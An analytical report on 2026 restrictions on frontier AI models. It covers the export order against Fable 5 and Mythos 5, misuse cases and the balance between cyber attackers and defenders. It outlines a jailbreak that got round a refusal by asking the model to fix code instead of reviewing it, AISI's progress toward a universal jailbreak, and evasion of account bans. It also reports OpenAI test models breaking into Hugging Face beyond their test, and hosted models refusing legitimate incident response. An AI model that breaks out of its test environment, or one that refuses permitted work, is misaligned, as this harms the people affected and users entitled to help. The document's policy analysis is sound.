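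The order did not bar Americans, but they lost access too, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users the order covered. Anthropic says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't establish citizenship. The company could have asked customers for passports, as Greenblatt proposed for his biology service, but it could hardly have done so in one afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its other models stayed available throughout.

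On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that they included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that set out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again.

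### What Amazon's researchers had found

An Amazon spokesperson said the company doesn't share details of its discussions with governments about security. Most of what is public about the report therefore comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but fixed it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws. But defenders make that request every day, and Moussouris doesn't think it counts as a bypass.

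In Anthropic's tests, eight other models could reproduce the Amazon researchers' exploit demonstration, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. These three also found the same flaws, though Anthropic considers them less capable than Fable 5.

Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result. About 100 security professionals made a similar claim in an open letter, writing that AI had been finding flaws and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report, so they were relying on their general experience of other models. The claim that the bypass gave attackers nothing new is plausible, but Anthropic's own tests are the only direct evidence for it.

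Those tests used known and planted flaws, which are probably easier to find than the ones that made Mythos famous. If an attacker used the same wording to ask Fable 5 to fix a program whose flaws weaker models miss, the attacker might learn something new. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models, but a test on easy code could not rule out that it would expose one on hard code.

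### The government's reasons

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. As Fortune (2026) summarises it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, officials asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said the administration then issued the order reluctantly. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a source close to the company who denies this account, saying Anthropic received no details and never refused to fix anything. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

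They may also have worried about unauthorised access to the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports concern in the White House that an organisation had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which organisation or how. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's statement withdrawing the controls, which referred to the models' "diversion risks", the usual export control term for the risk that goods will reach people who shouldn't have them.

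If officials feared that a Chinese organisation already had Mythos, Anthropic's tests on weaker models did not address that fear, and a better filter on Fable 5 would not either. In September Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to train other models on outputs from Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, but that does not rule out unauthorised use of those models.

Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the British government's AISI, said his team needed only a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions from Fable 5 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). After two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task. AISI described this as "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said on the day of the order that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with AISI's account but does not mention AISI's progress.

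According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, praised both the old and the new safeguards. Only Anthropic's account of their judgement is public. If that account is correct, one part of the department thought highly of the safeguards that another part had found too weak.

### What the repair cost

Moussouris predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The first prediction was too strong, at least for the specific technique, because Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks it over 99% of the time. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, which would mean a tenth as many failures as 99%.) The second was correct, since the classifier also raises more false alarms.

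In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that these false alarms occur during routine coding and debugging, which defenders do every day. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so when the classifier blocks them, they have to make do with Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has given no figure for the extra false alarms, and without one the 99% figure means little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers try the technique 1,000 times a month while honest programmers send 10 million coding requests. A classifier that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and an extra 0.5% of the honest ones stops 990 attempts and 50,000 more honest requests. That could still be worthwhile if each attacker's request did great harm, but if eight other models would have helped the attackers just as well, blocking them prevents almost no harm, and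 even a very low rate of false alarms is too high. On Anthropic's own evidence, then, the new classifier's main benefit was helping to end the suspension.

Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and hopes it will prevent a repeat. Of the scale's four criteria, the Amazon technique would score low on the first, how much it adds to existing tools, and high on the last, how easily others can find it. The draft gives no rule for combining the scores, and the choice of rule can change how severe a jailbreak appears. If each criterion runs from 0 to 3 and the technique gets 0, 2, 1 and 3, adding the scores gives 6 out of 12, which looks moderately serious, but multiplying them gives zero. Multiplying seems more accurate, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools does no extra harm however many people know about it.

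For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to devastate a power grid or banking system, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. The severity scale would have prevented the June order only if officials had accepted Anthropic's score and the jailbreak was really their main concern.

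### Whether the suspension prevented any misuse

The obvious way to test the suspension's effect would be to compare attacks before, during and after it, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short for a baseline. Moussouris says that attackers carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models. She offers no data, but attackers would probably do this if other models could do the same work.

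Anthropic's September report gives some indirect evidence. Except for one attempt to train another model on Claude's answers, all the misuse it describes took place on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the order did not affect. Fable 5 had been back on sale for two months by the end of the period it covers, so either attackers were mostly using other models, or they used Fable 5 in ways that Anthropic failed to notice. Anthropic credits the model's safeguards. If it is right, access control was already preventing most of the misuse that the suspension could have prevented.

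If the order was meant to prevent a rare disaster, as a defender could argue, 18 days without one don't show whether it worked. The harm it did is easier to see, because companies using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost access to it for at least two weeks.

### Five biology projects

Anthropic's report covers seven kinds of activity, from cyberattacks to software for conventional weapons. The company says it chose notable rather than typical cases. Five of the cases concern biology. Anthropic banned the accounts involved in each and withholds the names of the institutions and countries.

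| Project | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible | The classifier blocked the requests |
| Research on how avian influenza adapts to mammals | Classifiers kept the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | The classifier let it through, and Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
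| Catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them, with new medicines as the stated aim | The classifier let most of the work through |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | The classifier let most of the work through |

The chikungunya application came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Wain-Hobson noted that the operator returned quickly after the ban in May. According to Anthropic's report, the platform was built to use another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and the operator later extended this arrangement. The classifier and the ban denied the researchers some of Claude's help, but the virus research continued, and Claude helped to edit its results.

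The influenza case offers more support for restrictions. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the two weaker models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, much less than a stronger model could have given. A restriction can therefore reduce uplift even when a blocked user persists, if the user is left with a much weaker model.

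In the other three cases, the classifier worked as Anthropic had designed it. It is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and these cases involved trained scientists working on subjects that could lead to medicines as well as weapons.

### What Anthropic doesn't know about these scientists

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody with a biological weapon, and called the situation "incredibly nuanced". If misuse means deliberate harm, Anthropic has not shown that any of the five projects was misuse. In the fourth and fifth cases, it banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use its models.

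Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic mentions Biopreparat, a Soviet programme to develop biological weapons that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Such people would give a sincere but false answer if asked about their purpose in a know-your-customer check. Checking the institution might work better. Anthropic first became suspicious of the chikungunya application because of its content and because a military institute was due to carry out the research.

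Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. The company says most were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable potential for harm, but it doesn't say how many did.

Anthropic concludes from these cases that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users, much as Greenblatt had proposed. It reaches this conclusion partly because classifiers could not judge intent, but a programme for trusted users would also have to judge intent, although with more information about each applicant.

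### How banned users come back

Most of the biology users reached Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. Some went through resellers, who supply access using accounts registered elsewhere under false identities or with stolen credentials. The account used to draft the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Banning the account cut off all of them, but each could go to another reseller.

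A large organisation can replace accounts even faster. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Copying a model like this isn't misuse in the sense used here, but a well-funded attacker could replace banned accounts in the same way.

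Some attackers use stolen access keys instead of opening their own accounts. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026, working for a month entirely with keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic can cancel a stolen key once it notices the theft, but this also cuts off the customer who owns it, and the thief may have other stolen keys.

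CrowdStrike, which tracks more than 290 groups of attackers, has observed them abusing companies' AI systems. In one campaign, attackers sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but its evidence is independent of Anthropic's.

Attack methods also survive bans. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign, which it calls GTG-1002, that used AI to carry out highly autonomous attacks. By September 2026 the company was finding the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Free attack software now provides much of what the campaign's operators had built themselves. Banning the operators could not stop the method from spreading, and others might have thought of it anyway.

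Restrictions on the strongest models seem to have worked better than bans on accounts. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says all of them failed. Staff at Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, reportedly tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills and gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

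If these accounts are accurate, a determined user can nearly always find some capable model, but not necessarily the best one. How much a restriction achieves then depends on how much better the best model is than the one the user can find. It was no better for the flaws in the Amazon report, but apparently much better for the influenza research.

### Hackers on DeepSeek

According to Ding and Anderson, CrowdStrike found in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A hacker who runs the model privately has no account that Anthropic or the US government could close.

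This proves that attackers have an alternative to closed American models, but it doesn't prove substitution, which would require the same group to use a closed model, lose access and then move to DeepSeek. Some of these hackers may have chosen DeepSeek because it was cheap. The number of countries also doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or how much the model contributed to them.

Even identifying which model a hacker used can be difficult. Anthropic says that in July 2026 DeepSeek was secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers. A hacker who used DeepSeek's own service at that time might have been getting help from Claude without knowing it. This could not happen to someone running a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model.

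Other attackers had prepared for losing access. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that ran offline without Claude. A Chinese developer of electronic warfare software was already running its own model alongside Claude.

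### Why counting bans doesn't measure harm prevented

Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A larger number the following year could mean that Anthropic had become better at catching attackers, that there were more attackers, or that the same people were opening more accounts.

The invented figures below show how misleading a count can be. The users each company bans would otherwise do 200 units of harm, spread evenly over a year.

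| All figures invented | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1,000 | 100 |
| People behind the accounts | 10 | 100 |
| Harm each person would do in a year | 20 | 2 |
| What they do after the ban | All return after a week | Half give up, half return at once |
| Harm prevented | About 4 | 100 |

Company A bans ten times as many accounts but prevents about one twenty-fifth as much harm. Its bans stop each attacker for one week out of 52.

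How much harm a ban prevents also depends on its timing. A ban before an attack may prevent all of the harm, but one that comes after the theft of a million records prevents only what the thief would have done next. In its cases on conventional weapons, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to an operation, which it says shut the operation down. But the Yemeni group still had its offline tools, so closing its accounts did not necessarily end its programme.

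Counts can also understate the benefit. They leave out people who don't attempt an attack for fear of being caught. And if a company shares what it has learned, its rivals may stop the same person. Anthropic says it passed information about several of its cases to other AI companies and governments.

Anthropic's published cases don't show how often blocked users typically find a substitute either. In the simple model of harm at the start, a ban did better than a structural measure only if fewer than about 44% of blocked users found one, and the cases are not enough to tell whether the true rate is below that. People who give up after a ban rarely make interesting case studies, so a collection of notable cases probably overrepresents people who return, but it also leaves out those who return unnoticed.

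Tracking people instead of accounts would give better data. For each operator it banned, a company could record how long the person took to return and which model they used next. It would need help from other companies to find people who had moved to a competitor, and nobody could see what people did with a downloaded model. Companies could also hire testers to get banned on purpose and measure how much time and money it takes them to regain access.

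A company could estimate what a ban takes away from a user by running the user's requests on freely available models, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. If those models do the job equally well, the ban takes away little. The company could also publish how much damage an operation had done before the ban, and how many bans it later reversed because the user was innocent.

Anthropic describes criminals who trade stolen access to its models, and the price of that access might provide another measure. A lasting rise after a wave of bans would suggest that access had become harder to get, at least for attackers without much money. If the price fell back within days, that would suggest the sellers had replaced their accounts.

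## Cyberattacks: whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software, so cybersecurity is the hardest case for restrictions on AI models. A ban that stops attackers from finding flaws also stops defenders, unless someone can tell the two apart. In the simple model of harm, wide access raises the share of attackers who have the capability but may lower the chance that their attacks succeed. The net effect depends on how quickly each side can act on the flaws an AI model finds.

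### From a flaw to an installed repair

An attacker needs to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it before the target installs a patch. Defenders have more to do. Somebody must find the flaw, check that it is real and report it privately to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers then write, test and release a patch, and every user has to install it. By convention, finders wait 90 days before they publish a flaw, or about 45 days after the patch if one comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The delay gives users time to install the patch.

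AI has made finding flaws and writing exploits much faster. It can also draft patches, but people still check the reports, make sure a patch doesn't break anything, and decide when to interrupt a running system to install it. Anthropic reports that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

The invented figures below assume that an attacker and a defender start looking on the same day and find the same flaw.

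| Days (all figures invented) | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 60 | 1 |
| Attacker writes an exploit | 20 | 1 |
| Defender checks and reports the flaw | 10 | 10 |
| Maintainer writes a patch | 14 | 14 |
| Users install it | 40 | 40 |
| Attacker is ready on day | 80 | 2 |
| Users are safe on day | 124 | 65 |
| Days of exposure | 44 | 63 |

AI nearly halves the time the defender needs, but users are exposed for longer because AI helps the attacker even more. A 60-day head start for the defender would cut the exposure to 3 days. Without a head start, halving the time taken by the last three defensive steps would cut it to 31 days. If the developer found the flaw before releasing the program, users would not be exposed.

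### What the models can do

The clearest results on attack come from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step network attack. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs in April 2026, and a newer version of the model later completed it in six of ten. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, notes in an opinion piece for Transformer, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten.

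Ten runs are too few to rank models with such similar results. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three runs more than a third of the time. The trend is clearer than the ranking, since GPT-6 Astra and its successor later broke into even AISI's better-defended network.

The best evidence on defence comes from Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws with Mythos Preview for a single release, Firefox 150.

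So the new model was better at both attack and repair. These results can't show which side gained more, because steps through a simulated network and repairs to a browser can't be measured on the same scale. Mozilla also has a paid security team and can send updates straight to its users, which most organisations that maintain software cannot match.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by offering Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 to 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the company's promise to give them up to $100 million in credits for using the model, as well as flaws that Anthropic had already found. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone undetected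 for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic withheld most details so that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws before users had patches. That is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the claim. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objects to this secrecy and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

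There is more public evidence on open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list that quoted the dashboard's counts. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
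|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic may not know about every patch, and it sent nearly two thirds of the reports without an independent check, so some are false.

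Anthropic pays outside security firms to check some of the findings, and by November they had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they had reviewed. Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so the reports can be much less useful to maintainers than that figure suggests. One example is curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose maintainers enrolled in OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic sends projects its findings to check for themselves. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the curl maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine.

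Patrick Garrity, who wrote that analysis, is the project's most persistent critic. His company sells data on software flaws. In his earlier *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, he reported that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. He also found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

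Garrity's claim that repairs have stalled is weaker. He relies on Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, where the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 between September and November, to 217. Over the same period, the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so it may be out of date, but Garrity is right that the two counts don't match.

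He also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws he credits to Anthropic, and he takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally be a sign that the flaws were fixed before attackers could exploit them. The figure also doesn't cover the thousands of flaws that Anthropic hasn't published.

### Who was left out

The first partners included few organisations from power, water or healthcare. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, partly to fill these gaps. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and the project had reached only about 200. Axios' *Anthropic and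 OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

As with the MikroTik repairs, organisations without access still benefit when a partner repairs software that they also use, but these repairs don't fix weak passwords or badly configured networks.

Since October, more people have been able to apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include its Mythos models:

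- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including volunteer maintainers, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access covers writing exploits and testing networks with the owner's permission. Only organisations can apply, and they need evidence such as professional certificates or past test reports.
- Specialized Access covers the riskiest tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move to this tier.

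An independent researcher can therefore use Mythos to confirm a flaw but cannot get approval to write exploits with it. Applicants also need a paid account, and Anthropic keeps their data to monitor for misuse unless they have an exemption.

### The argument for wide access

Security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks such programmes are far too narrow. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models makes us* (2026), he argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He also thinks defenders have more to gain, because skilled attackers can already get into any organisation they choose, while defenders are losing and have a strong reason to adopt new tools.

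The point about control is the strongest of these, since a developer who finds a flaw before release can fix it before attackers can exploit it. The number of defenders matters less, because even a million of them don't help a hospital unless some work on its systems or on software it uses. If skilled attackers can already get in anywhere, the main danger is that AI lets unskilled ones do the same.

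Saxe proposes making the hacking abilities of closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He says attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on models whose owners watch for them and block them. Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts for cyber misuse, which suggests he is wrong about this. But the bans also show that monitoring catches some attackers, which supports the rest of his proposal.

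He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help attackers, but considers it more dangerous for democracies to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers. This argument is about dependence on China, so a reader could reject it and still accept his case for wide access to closed models.

In July 2026 Saxe wrote that AI had mostly improved attackers' existing methods, especially phishing and research on targets, and that the crisis supporters of restriction had predicted had not arrived. This is fair evidence about the models attackers had used until then, but weaker evidence about models that write whole exploits, which had been public for only a few weeks.

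Krikorian argues that the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 addressed the wrong problem, because the real one is underfunded code that the same models could help repair. He accepts that export controls can buy time, and he doesn't claim that other available models match Mythos. He thinks openness has consistently favoured defenders, because they are more numerous and better coordinated.

Automated bug-finding tools offer some support for this view. One such tool, a fuzzer, feeds a program huge amounts of malformed input and records what makes it crash. Anyone can run a fuzzer, but Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs them continuously on open-source projects, so maintainers often learn of a flaw first. Anthropic modelled OSS Scanner on OSS-Fuzz. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* explains that Anthropic rescans each project at intervals and tells the maintainers what it finds.

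The comparison between AI models and fuzzers is limited because a fuzzer only finds crashes. Turning a crash into an attack takes considerable skill that few people had, which gave maintainers time to fix the bug. A model that also writes the exploit removes much of this protection, while maintainers still need time to check the report and release a fix.

### The argument for a head start

Supporters of a head start mostly agree with Saxe about the long run. Anthropic expects that models like Mythos will eventually let developers catch most flaws before release, but it worries about the period before then, when people find flaws faster than they patch them. A joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations are likely to be overwhelmed in the near term.

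In June Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. A head start lets defenders use that time to repair the software that most other organisations depend on. Krikorian's best example actually supports this approach, because Mozilla made its 271 repairs while almost nobody else had Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on the same day, attackers could have looked for the same flaws while Mozilla was still fixing them.

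The head start helped open-source projects less, because their maintainers had enough reports but too little time to deal with them. Wider access would not have helped them and might have made things worse, since more people would have reported the same flaws.

Organisations that scan their own code can fix flaws much faster. Anthropic attributes this to their control over the code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Customers of its Claude Security product, which finds flaws and suggests patches, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. *AI thinks different* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Both figures come from Anthropic and neither shows how severe the problems were, but they suggest that wide access helps most when whoever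 finds a flaw can also repair it.

In August Anthropic began offering customers results from its strongest model without access to the model itself. Claude Security uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers cannot ask the model for anything else, such as an exploit. This safeguard works better for private code than for open-source software, which anyone can copy. An attacker who got an account and passed off a copy as their own would receive a list of its flaws, though they would still need to write the exploits, perhaps with another model.

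The evidence therefore favours different policies for different defenders. A short head start makes sense for the makers of browsers, operating systems and other programs that millions of people use, provided they can patch quickly. Companies with their own code need a good scanner more than an unrestricted model. Volunteer maintainers need people and money. Anthropic initially donated $4 million to open-source organisations, compared with the $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. In August it added $35 million for open-source security, again in credits but partly to pay for patching.

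### Hugging Face and the models that refused

In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions using leading AI models through commercial services. Safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploits.

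Fortune (2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, ran it on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that this intrusion had arisen while it was evaluating models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* explains that the intruders were OpenAI's own models, taking part in an internal test of hacking ability. Nobody intended the harm, so the case isn't misuse, and it isn't evidence of how often criminals can do the same. But it does show what can happen to a defender who needs help urgently, because the log would have looked much the same if criminals had written the commands.

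Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. That is good advice for a company with the necessary hardware and staff, but it depends on someone publishing a capable model, which attackers can also download.

Approved access might also have solved the problem. Anthropic's lowest tier now covers incident response, which is what Hugging Face was trying to do. But approval takes two days, which is too long to wait during an incident, so a company would have to enrol beforehand. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still meet some refusals. Even with approval, Hugging Face would have had to send the log, including the stolen credentials, to Anthropic's computers.

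### Measures that help under either policy

Saxe and Anthropic disagree about who should have the models but recommend many of the same defences. Saxe lists the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks: administrator pages open to the internet, accounts without a second login step, old software with known flaws, users with too many permissions, networks with no internal barriers, and poor logging. Anthropic recommends faster patching, safer default settings, second login steps and full logs. Most of these defences work even against unknown flaws. If an intruder gets in through one, for example, internal barriers still limit the damage.

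Neither Saxe nor Anthropic estimates what these measures cost or how many attacks they would prevent. There is a measured result for one related technique, reducing the code an outsider can reach. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects and reported 493 problems. In 94 cases, a combination of settings turned off a security control with no warning to the administrator. One combination, which had existed for 21 years, let anyone connect to a server that was supposed to require a certificate.

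In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental code that a stranger could reach before logging in, even if the administrator had disabled the feature. The maintainers moved a check to run earlier. Claude then found two ways around the new check, which the maintainers closed in the next version. Together the changes reduced the code that a stranger can reach in a standard installation by about a fifth. Break-ins may not fall by the same amount, because the flaws that matter may be in the remaining code, but one set of changes protects everyone who installs the new version.

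Faster releases also help, though they put a burden on the people who prepare them. In October 2026, the maintainers of curl brought a release forward by a few weeks after they received a report of one significant flaw. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, says the release would also repair 21 less serious ones. Users could then fix all 22 flaws by updating, but attackers could study the repairs for clues about how to break into computers that had not been updated.

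## Biological and chemical weapons: restricting models or guarding the physical steps

The case for structural measures is stronger for biological and chemical weapons than for network attacks, which require only a computer. Someone who wants to kill people with a pathogen or a poison also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. An AI model can advise on these but cannot supply the materials, so a seller, a colleague or the police may still stop the attempt, whichever model the person consulted.

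Other features of these weapons strengthen the case for restrictions. Nobody can reverse a pandemic, and a pathogen may spread long before a vaccine is ready, whereas a software company can repair a flaw after the first attack. Far fewer people legitimately need detailed help with dangerous pathogens than with software flaws, so a restriction blocks fewer honest users. Chemical weapons are less extreme because a poison doesn't reproduce, so it harms only the people it reaches.

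Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* describes terrorists' experiments with biological and chemical weapons since 2001 as crude and not very lethal, but argues that AI and synthetic biology could change this. Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* is more sceptical, because terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. That preference is reassuring only while biological weapons remain expensive and unreliable. Even a small attack can be very disruptive. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, but 32,000 took preventive antibiotics and cleaning the postal buildings cost more than $200 million.

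### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on uplift comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In summer 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

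Participants worked alone, without written protocols or a teacher, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. A laboratory virus served as a stand-in. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded.

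So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence about the size of any effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

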